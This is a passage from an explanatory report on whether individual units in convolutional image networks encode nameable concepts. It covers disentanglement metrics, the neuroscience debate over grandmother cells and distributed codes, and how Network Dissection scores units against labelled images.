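# Individual Units in Convolutional Networks: Measuring the Concepts They Encode and Whether They Are Disentangled

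## What is a unit in a convolutional network, and what would it mean for it to encode a concept?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The layers between the picture and the output are called hidden layers, and they contain hidden units, each of which measures something about the picture. Training determines what each unit measures, without an engineer specifying it. During training, the network's weights are adjusted until its scores match the labels on a large collection of example images.

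Some of the resulting units respond to things that people have words for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) opens with a unit that detects table lamps in a scene-recognition network and a unit that detects bicycle wheels in an object-recognition network. Neither network was constrained to break its task into nameable parts. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such units. They may be the parts from which the network builds its answer, in which case one could understand a network by examining its units one at a time. Or each nameable unit may be a partial view of a pattern that spans many units. Deciding between these interpretations requires measurement, which in turn requires exact definitions of "unit" and "encode".

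### How a layer makes activation maps

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 positions across and as deep as the stack of grids the layer receives. The layer places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole input. The results, arranged by position, form a grid called the filter's activation map. A layer with 96 filters produces a stack of 96 maps, which the next layer takes as its input.

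Most networks of this kind then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every number in every map. (The word "unit" in that name is unrelated to the units this report discusses.) The function, max(0, x), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, two consecutive convolutional layers would be equivalent to one larger weighted sum, so the network would gain nothing from the extra layer.

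A small example shows the whole procedure. The grayscale image below is 4 by 4 pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, and has a bright block at the lower right. The layer has three filters.

```
image        filter A     filter B     filter C
0 0 0 0      -1  1        -1 -1         1  1
0 0 1 1      -1  1         1  1         1  1
0 0 1 1      bias 0       bias 0       bias -3
0 0 1 1
```

At the centre of the image the patch is 0 1 over 0 1. Filter A gives −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, because the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right. Filter B compares top with bottom and gives 0. Filter C gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0; only a fully bright patch gets past its bias. Each filter fits in nine positions, so after the ReLU the layer's output is three maps of 3 by 3:

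```
map A        map B        map C
0 1 0        0 1 2        0 0 0
0 2 0        0 0 0        0 0 1
0 2 0        0 0 0        0 0 1
```

Map A marks the block's left edge, map B marks its top edge, and map C marks its interior. If the bright block were on the left of the image, filter A would give −2 along the block's right edge, and the ReLU would set that value to 0. Map A therefore registers only edges that go from dark to bright, reading left to right.

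### Why one unit is a whole channel

The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* treat each entry of an activation map as a separate neuron that shares its weights with its neighbours. By that count, the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives 500,000 for the whole network.

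But the 3,025 entries of one map in that first layer all use the same 363 weights and the same bias, so they compute the same function at different positions in the image. For this reason, studies of concepts in convolutional networks mostly count the channel, meaning one filter together with its activation map, as one unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite parts of a network, uses "neuron" for a single position and "channel" for the whole map. Here "unit" always means the channel. AlexNet's five convolutional layers then have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, or 1,376 in all.

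Weight sharing is a design choice based on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The course notes give centred photographs of faces as an example where this assumption fails, because eyes and hair appear in predictable places. According to the notes, sharing also reduces the number of parameters in AlexNet's first layer from over 105 million to 34,944.

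### Units as axes, and directions between them

At each position, the small layer above yields three numbers, one per map. They are (2, 0, 0) on the left edge of the block, (1, 1, 0) at its upper left corner, and (0, 0, 1) inside it. Each triple can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer of 256 units has a 256-dimensional space. To get one vector for a whole image, a researcher can reduce each map to its average or maximum. The numbers have no physical units, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out, so an activation of 2 means little until it is compared with the same unit's activations on other inputs.

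A direction in this space is a weighted sum of units. This is the definition that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use, and a single unit is then just the direction that puts all its weight on one axis. Take the direction with weight 1 on A, 1 on B and 0 on C. Its map is the sum of the first two maps:

```
0 2 2
0 2 0
0 2 0
```

This traces the outline of the block at an even strength, including the corner. None of the three units has that map, but the layer still contains the outline, and the next layer can easily use it because its filters compute weighted sums of this kind. So a layer can contain a concept that no single unit matches. There are also infinitely many directions and only a few hundred units, so the claim that units deserve special attention needs an argument.

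### The networks and datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from four families of networks, all published between 2012 and 2015, and two collections of photographs.

- AlexNet is the smallest, with the five convolutional layers described above.
- VGG-16 is a plain, deeper stack of thirteen convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters.
- GoogLeNet, which some authors call InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their maps.
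- ResNet adds the input of each block of layers back to the block's output, which makes very deep networks trainable; Bau and colleagues use a version with 152 layers.
- ImageNet, in the form used for training, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects.
- Places has images of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, in two versions: Places205 (2.4 million images, 205 classes) and Places365 (1.6 million images, 365 classes).

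### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher calls some unit a cat detector. That can mean any of the following:

1. The unit responds to cats.
2. It responds only to cats.
3. No other unit in the layer carries information about cats.
4. The network uses the unit to deal with cats.

People often run these together, and evidence for one of them can leave the rest wide open.

The best-documented case of a unit responding to a concept is probably the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe in an early layer of GoogLeNet. They generated images to maximise each unit's activation and got curves. They looked up the ImageNet photographs that activated the units most and found curves at the expected angle. They also tested the units on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation started. It is harder to show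 that a unit responds to nothing else, and even after these tests they claim only that any other stimuli must be rare or have weaker effects.

Unit 55 in the GoogLeNet layer "mixed4e" responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A test that used only pictures of cats would count it as a cat detector because it would miss the response to cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether a shared visual property might explain these responses and concluded that none did. They call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single thing pure.

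Even if a unit responds to only one concept, other units may also encode that concept. The same paper describes a unit for cars in the layer "mixed4c", which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that seem to respond mainly to dogs, so no single unit there is the successor to the car unit.

The claim about use concerns what later layers do with the unit's output. A unit might track cats perfectly while every later layer gives it a weight near zero, or later layers might use it to detect fur in general. Researchers can check this by reading the weights. Olah and colleagues report that the units which take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as we would expect if later layers use the detectors to find curves. Researchers can also ablate the unit, which means switching it off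 and observing how the output changes. Matching a unit to labelled images does not test use, and Bau and colleagues state that their score for alignment with concepts does not measure how much a layer helps to distinguish classes.

### What "disentangled" means

A single unit may respond to only one concept, and it may be the only unit that responds to that concept. A whole layer is "disentangled", in the sense used here, if each unit encodes at most one concept and each concept is encoded by one unit.

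That wording is tighter than some authors would accept. Bau and colleagues call a representation disentangled when it "aligns its variables with a meaningful factorization of the underlying problem structure", and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer follow-up, add units with a semantic interpretation, such as a face or a wheel. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the available metrics, find no definition that everyone accepts. Nor does *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024), though it reports common agreement on the two properties. Their names are a nuisance:

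| Property | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer |
|---|---|---|
| One concept per unit | disentanglement | modularity |
| One unit per concept | completeness | compactness |
| The concept's value can be recovered from the layer | informativeness | explicitness |

The middle column comes from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018), and the right-hand column comes from *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018). Ridgeway and Mozer arrived at nearly the same criteria independently. The word "disentanglement" is used both for the first row alone and for all three rows together, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) acknowledges.

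Both properties come in degrees, and Eastwood and Williams give a formula for each. They train a predictor to recover every concept from the units and note how important each unit i is for predicting each concept j, a number R<sub>ij</sub>. Dividing a unit's importances by their total gives shares P<sub>ij</sub>. The unit's disentanglement score is

D<sub>i</sub> = 1 − H(P<sub>i</sub>), with H(P<sub>i</sub>) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>K</sub> P<sub>ij</sub>

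where K is the number of concepts. H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The score is 1 if the unit matters for one concept only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The layer's score is an average that weights each unit by its total importance, so that dead units do not count. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept's shares across the units, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm.

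Three invented layers of three units, with cats and cars as the only concepts, show that the two scores can part company:

| Layer | Importance of units 1, 2, 3 for cats | The same for cars | Disentanglement | Completeness (cats, cars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cat units | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.37, 1 |
| One shared unit | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| One mixed unit | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.75 | 0.49, 0.49 |

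Eastwood and Williams applied the scores to 200,000 computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. With a random-forest predictor, principal component analysis, a classical statistical method, scored 0.50 for disentanglement and 0.52 for completeness. InfoGAN, a generative network trained to make inputs recoverable from the images it produces, scored 0.91 and 0.87. With a linear predictor, InfoGAN still scored higher than principal component analysis, but its scores fell to 0.75 and 0.72, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which predictor was used.

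Ridgeway and Mozer think the ideal should not require one unit per concept. An object's orientation, for example, is an angle. If one unit stores it in degrees, the value jumps from 360 back to 0, whereas two units storing its sine and cosine give neighbouring orientations similar values. They add that a network which must find the most compact code may get stuck in training. Their argument seems right for quantities like angles, but it is harder to see how it would apply to lamps. Curve detectors fall in between, because their completeness depends on what counts as a concept. A whole family of units shares the concept "orientation of a curve", so its completeness is low, but if each orientation counts as a separate concept, each may have its own unit in the same network.

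The list of factors was known for the teapot images because Eastwood and Williams had set each factor themselves, independently of the others. Photographs come with no such list, and their properties are also correlated. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type, so a unit that encodes one will also carry information about the other and score lower. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) also observes that the strict form of the definition often fits only toy datasets.

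Bau and colleagues fix a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts that people have labelled in images, and score how much the region where a unit responds overlaps the labelled region. If a unit matches several concepts, they keep the best match. In a fully local code, every unit would match exactly one concept. They do not expect hidden layers to align this perfectly, and cite earlier findings that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

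## How did the dispute over single-neuron and distributed codes begin?

The dispute over whether single units carry meaning is older than convolutional networks. Neuroscientists argued over the question for brain cells in the 1960s and 1970s, and psychologists argued over it again for small artificial networks in the 1980s. People who study image networks still use the arguments from both debates.

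### From fly detectors to grandmother cells

In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow reported that some cells in the frog's retina respond best to a small moving object. He suggested that these cells were fly detectors that helped the frog snap at insects. In *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, he said the idea came partly from the ethologists Lorenz and Tinbergen, who thought that simple animals react to crude cues picked out early in sensory processing.

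David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found a hierarchy in the visual cortex. Cells at one stage respond to a line at a certain angle, and cells at later stages respond to more specific shapes across a wider range of positions. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the hierarchy continues up to cells for a whole face, hand or place, which he called gnostic units. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, shows that Konorski also relied on evidence from injuries. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces specifically. Gross's laboratory later found cells in that region of the monkey brain that fire for faces and for hands. But even the most selective face cells usually also fired more weakly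 for a variety of other faces, which suggested to Gross that groups of these cells together identify a face.

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a fictional neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to one's mother. He removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, who afterwards remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

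Lettvin's story has thousands of cells for each person, and Gross's definition allows many cells with the same response. Critics often attack a version in which a single cell represents the grandmother, so that the concept of her is lost if the cell dies. A more serious test, taken from the story, is whether damage can remove one concept and leave the rest. *Grandmother cells* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object, and counts this against the idea that such cells cause recognition. This seems weak evidence, because a stroke destroys a patch of tissue and would spare or remove the concepts of many people together if their cells were intermingled.

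Barlow's 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation*, set out a "neuron doctrine" in five dogmas, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. He proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. In his view, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and a high firing rate means high certainty that this thing is present. Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells. According to Gross, he thought that a percept has too many dimensions for one cell. He called his neurons "cardinal cells", in reply to William James's idea of a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain, because there are more cardinals than popes. Today his proposal would count as a sparse code, in which only a few units are active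 at a time and each has a meaning on its own.

### The case for distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard account of the opposing position, which favors distributed codes. A local representation gives each thing its own computing element, while a distributed one represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which takes part in many patterns. Hinton and colleagues concede that local codes are easier to understand and to build by hand, but argue that distributed codes are more efficient and that their patterns do useful things without extra mechanisms.

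A code's efficiency matters most when the things it represents are made of parts. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether we have a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen. If we do, we have to explain whether it was set aside in advance or created when needed. A code with separate elements for size, colour and make doesn't need such a neuron.

The other main benefit of distributed codes is generalization. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues argue that a network with distributed codes makes this inference automatically. It represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns, so changing its connections for chimpanzees also changes how it responds to gorillas.

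Suppose, for example, that chimpanzees activate units 1 and 2, gorillas 1 and 3, gibbons 1 and 4, and orangutans 1 and 5, so that unit 1 amounts to "ape". A score for "likes onions" adds up the weights of the active units. All weights start at 0, and each correction is split equally between the active units. Training the network to give chimpanzees a score of 1 raises the weights of units 1 and 2 to 0.5 each, so gorillas score 0.5 without any training on them. Training then adds that gibbons and orangutans score 0, and repeats all three facts until the network's scores are correct. The weight of unit 1 falls to 0.25, that of unit 2 rises to 0.75, and the gorillas' score drops to 0.25. The weights now link the taste for onions mostly to chimpanzees rather than to apes in general, as Hinton and colleagues describe. With one unit per ape, the gorillas' score would stay at 0 throughout.

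A local network can imitate this if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues admit that local and distributed networks are then hard to tell apart, since many units are active in both. The local network still has one unit that serves as a "handle" for each concept, which makes it easy to attach a name to the concept and easy for the network's builder to know what its parts stand for. They warn that the sense of understanding this gives is often illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

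### What ten units can hold

Ten units that are either on or off can represent 10 items if each item has its own unit. If each item turns on exactly two units, they can represent 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. If every pattern represents an item, including the one with all units off, they can represent 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The gap widens quickly with size. The 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer would represent 256 items with one unit each, 32,640 with pairs, or about 10<sup>77</sup> with all patterns.

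The extra capacity makes the code ambiguous when two items are present at once. Suppose a unit is on whenever either item turns it on. The items {1,2} and {3,4} together activate units 1, 2, 3 and 4, but so do {1,3} and {2,4}, and {1,4} and {2,3}, so the activity doesn't identify which two items are present. The 45 items form 990 combinations of two, but these produce only 330 different sets of active units, and each set has exactly three readings. With a local code, all 45 combinations of two of its 10 items remain distinct. The ambiguity is worse if all 1,024 patterns are in use, because two items together then produce a pattern that already stands for one item.

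| | One unit per item | Two units per item | Every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| Two items at once | always readable | three possible readings | looks like one item |
| Other items affected by a fact learned about one | 0 | 16 | 991, if the item has five active units |
| One unit stops working | 1 item lost | 9 items weakened | 512 patterns left for 1,024 items |

The last row shows that distributed codes do not always survive damage better than local ones, contrary to a common belief. The pair code degrades gently because an item that loses one of its two units still turns on the other, and no other item then produces the same pattern. But when a code uses every possible pattern, losing one unit makes each item identical to another. Duplicating the units of a local code protects it from damage but reduces the number of items it can hold. Robustness depends on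 how much of its capacity a code leaves unused, and distributed codes have more capacity to spare.

Hinton and colleagues noted that a network cannot easily represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time if they are alternative patterns over the same units. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, they propose one group of units for the one who likes and another for the thing liked. A convolutional layer partly avoids this problem because it computes a separate set of values at each position. A dog on the left of an image and a car on the right need not interfere until a later layer or a researcher averages the values across positions. Interference is also rare if few items are ever present together, which is also part of the theory of superposition.

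### The cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston

For a long time nobody found a cell that came close to Lettvin's description. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory that includes the hippocampus.

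In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures made a cell fire and, later that day, showed the patient three to eight different views of the subjects in those pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The electrodes picked up 993 signals, of which 343 came from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the equipment could not separate. Only 132 signals responded to any picture, and these responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

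Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a signal responded to the same person across different pictures by measuring how well its firing separated that person's pictures from the rest. The score was the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared each score with those for 99 random sets of pictures, and 51 of the 132 signals scored higher than all 99. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and scored 1.00, though it did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. A third signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had identified both as the Opera House.

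These cells respond to something more abstract than an image. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue from later recordings that cells in this region mostly leave out sensory detail, which the cortex must supply for a full memory. But this does not show that each cell codes for only one person, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that conclusion. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different individuals or to an individual and an object. The sessions also covered a tiny share of what the patients could recognise, yet the team found effective pictures in about half an hour, which would be very lucky if each cell responded to only one person or object.

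Waydo and colleagues turned this last point into an estimate in 2006, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues took it up again in 2008. The reasoning works with round numbers. Typically, about 15 of 100 recorded cells respond to at least one of 100 pictures. If each cell responds to any given thing with probability *a*, and all cells are equally selective, then

1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.15, so *a* ≈ 0.0016

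The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, so about 1.6 million would respond to each thing. If a person can recognise 10,000 things, each cell would respond to about 16 of them. If each cell responded to only one, only about 1 cell in 100 would have responded to any of the pictures. Published estimates are lower, at about a million cells per concept or fewer, because the pictures show people the patients know well, who probably have more cells than average. Electrodes also tend to miss cells that almost never fire, so the true code could be sparser still. The Aniston cell is consistent with cells responding to more than one thing, since in a session the next day it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

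### Bowers's defence and the problem of what a cell means

The recordings encouraged the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers to defend local codes. In *Psychological Review* in 2009, he argued that local models fit single-cell recordings better than the distributed models of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's school do. Most neuroscientists treated grandmother cells as a joke, but Zimmer (2009), in *Discover*, summed up Bowers's message as a call to take the idea seriously. Bowers also argued that critics misunderstand local models. In these models, the unit for one word or face can become partly active for a similar one, so weak firing for other faces does not refute a local code.

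David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had considered too narrow a range of distributed codes, and that anyone defending local codes has to specify what a local unit means. In his answer the same year, Bowers argued that the distributed models were the biologically implausible ones.

The demand to specify meaning seems to me the hardest to meet, and the recordings show why.

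One cell fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. We could describe it as encoding two concepts, or as encoding the single concept "Jedi". If theorists can broaden a concept after seeing the data, no recording can count against a local code. Bau and colleagues avoid this problem in image networks by fixing their list of concepts before they test any unit, though their results then depend on the list. Bowers's group later studied the question in image networks too.

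Some cells encode a precise property that no word describes. Chang and Tsao found in 2017 that each face cell in macaques fires in proportion to a face's position along one axis in a space of possible faces. Identifying a person therefore takes a group of these cells, and about 200 are enough to locate any face in the space.

### Mixed selectivity

Other cells respond to combinations of seemingly unrelated things. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many cells there have mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depends on several aspects of the task at once. The researchers could still read each aspect from the population after they removed each individual cell's selectivity for it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) cites this among several studies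 in which cells with ambiguous responses carried a good deal of information about the task, especially when analysed together.

Mixed cells may look muddled to an observer, but they can also make possible some computations that clean cells could not do alone. For example, a later cell might need to fire when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds. If its only inputs are a cell for A and a cell for B, no choice of weights and threshold will work, because each input alone must exceed the threshold, so the two together exceed it as well. Adding a mixed cell that fires only when both conditions hold solves the problem. If the mixed cell has a weight of −2 and the others have a weight of 1, the sum is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

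### What each side predicts for a trained network

A network that classifies images has a local code at its output, because its designers assign one output to each class. The dispute concerns the hidden layers, whose units have no assigned meanings. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can do experiments on artificial networks that they can't do on brains, because they can record every unit's response to any image and switch off exactly the units they choose.

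If the hidden code is local, a cat unit should respond little or not at all to anything unrelated to cats, however many images a researcher tries. Switching it off should impair the recognition of cats and little else, unless other units duplicate it. Individual units should also match concepts far better than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

If the code is fully distributed, most units should respond to unrelated things, and switching off any one unit should slightly impair recognition of many classes. Concepts should be readable from combinations of units, and we would have no reason to expect single units to match concepts better than random directions do.

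In a sparse code, each concept activates a handful of units, and each unit responds to a few concepts. Such a unit would look like a detector for one concept in a small test, but a larger test might show that it responds to others. The Aniston cell, for example, also responded when the patient saw a picture of Lisa Kudrow.

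## How does Network Dissection match a unit to a concept?

To test such predictions on an image network, researchers need to know what each unit responds to. They can find out directly by looking at the images that activate a unit most and naming what they have in common. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* for two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on Places205's scenes. Network Dissection automates their procedure.

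### Naming units by hand

The team first had to find out which part of an image a unit was responding to. A unit at the end of the last convolutional stage can take its input from a square 195 pixels wide, but its response may depend on a much smaller area. They covered one patch of 11 by 11 pixels at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the scene network, the area that mattered to a unit's response was only about 72 pixels wide on average. They could then show people the relevant region of each image instead of the whole photograph.

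Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at the 60 regions that activated a unit most. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and put the theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the team mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit. A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the team counted themes only for these.

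In the last stage of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a particular type of lamp. The training data had no labels for these objects. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it is the best clue. So the network seems to have learned detectors for the objects that help it tell scenes apart. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relies on textures or parts.

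This kind of precision is the share of images activating the unit that contain a lamp, so it doesn't measure how many lamps the unit misses. The procedure is also slow, and two workers may use different words for the same thing. These problems don't matter much for 20 or so units, but the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 alone has 2,048.

### A labelled collection to test against

Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a collection of images in which people had already marked the concepts. They assembled it from five existing datasets: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. The labels fall into six categories.

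| Category | Labels | Average number of images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | a region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | a region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | a region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels, labelled by a program |

These counts add up to 1,376, more than the stated total of 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words belong to two categories. For example, "door" can name an object in a room or a part of a car.

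To merge the five datasets, the team combined labels that were synonyms, but excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's left front leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From activations to a score

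Network Dissection treats each unit as if it were built to outline a concept, and measures how well it does so for each concept in turn, without further training. The network processes every Broden image, and the researchers store the activation map *A*<sub>k</sub>(x) of unit k for each image x.

Network Dissection then sets a threshold *T*<sub>k</sub> for the unit that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Each unit needs its own threshold because activations have no common scale across units. For example, a map in AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 = 169 values, so 60,000 images would give about 10.1 million values per unit. About 51,000 of these would exceed the threshold, which is less than one position per image on average.

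The 13 by 13 map is much coarser than a photograph, so the next step enlarges it to the size of the labelled image. The researchers place each value at the centre of its receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect it, and fill in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation. If two neighbouring values, 0 and 8, are 16 pixels apart, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets a value of 2. The pixels whose value reaches *T*<sub>k</sub> form the unit's mask, *M*<sub>k</sub>(x).

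The people who labelled the dataset supply a second mask, *L*<sub>c</sub>(x), which contains the pixels that show concept c. The score compares the two:

IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> |*M*<sub>k</sub>(x) ∩ *L*<sub>c</sub>(x)| / Σ<sub>x</sub> |*M*<sub>k</sub>(x) ∪ *L*<sub>c</sub>(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Network Dissection sums both counts over the images before dividing, so a unit's response in an image without lamps still lowers its score for lamps.

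Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 pixels. The unit marks 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both masks. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, and the IoU is 2,000 / 23,000, or about 0.087.

Some images have no labels of a given category. Most photographs of rooms, for example, have no texture labels even though they may contain stripes, and a unit's response to those stripes should not count as an error. For each concept, the sums therefore include only images with at least one label from the same category. This also excludes real errors on the other images. If a unit for stripes also fires on car doors, those errors may not lower its score, as long as the cars are in images without texture labels.

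A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. A unit can exceed this threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the label with the highest IoU. They measure how interpretable a layer is by counting the different labels assigned to its units.

### How demanding is a score of 0.04?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues do not explain it, and that even the best units they show reach only about 0.3. That figure is consistent with Bau and colleagues' project page, where the units shown as detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes score from 0.058 to 0.293.

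In the lamp example, if the unit marked its 5,000 pixels at random, about 2% of them, or 100, would fall on lamps, for an IoU of 0.004. To reach the cut-off of 0.04, it has to place about 962 pixels on lamps, nearly ten times as many as by chance. A unit at the cut-off therefore has a real association with lamps. But 81% of the area it marks is something else, and it misses 95% of the lamp pixels, so calling it a "lamp detector" overstates how well it matches the concept.

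Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its label. Readers can judge that from the unit's own score.

### What the fixed mask size rules out

The size of the mask limits how high a score can be. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the method, describes the mask as a fixed 0.5% of the pixels in the entire dataset. This percentage is approximate because a single high value surrounded by low ones covers a smaller share of the activation map after interpolation enlarges it. The arithmetic below is derived from the definitions and is not a result that Bau and colleagues report.

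The IoU of two regions is highest when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger one, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. An IoU of at least 0.04 is therefore possible only if neither area is more than 25 times the other. If the unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, the concept must cover at least 0.5% / 25 = 0.02% of them and at most 0.5% × 25 = 12.5%.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
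|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 2% (the lamps above) | 0.25 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

The lamp unit's 0.087 is thus about a third of the highest score any unit could get for those lamps. A unit could score 1 only for a concept that covers exactly as much of the dataset as the unit's mask. Anyone who objects that the best units reach only 0.3 should take this limit into account.

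Colours are hard to detect because they cover so much of the dataset. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the dataset on average, which limits a unit's IoU to at most 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5%, as grey or brown might, cannot count as detected even if a unit responds to nothing else.

Restricting the comparison by category can shift these limits, because *m* and *c* are then shares of the pixels in images labeled for that category. Suppose images with texture labels contain a tenth of all pixels and half of the mask of a unit for stripes. The mask then covers 2.5% of the pixels in those images, and a texture could match the unit only if it covers between 0.1% and 62.5% of them. If those images contain only a hundredth of the mask, *m* is 0.05% and the upper limit is 1.25%. Each of the 47 textures covers about 2% of those images on average,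 so a typical texture could not match that unit.

### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels on AlexNet trained on Places205 by comparing them with human descriptions. Zhou and colleagues describe how these were collected in the longer follow-up. Three raters looked at each unit's top image patches and described the unit in a short phrase. The most common phrase became the human label, or the phrase with the highest confidence if all three disagreed. Raters then judged whether this label was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable only if it was.

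For each interpretable unit, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had produced it. In the table, conv1 to conv5 are AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

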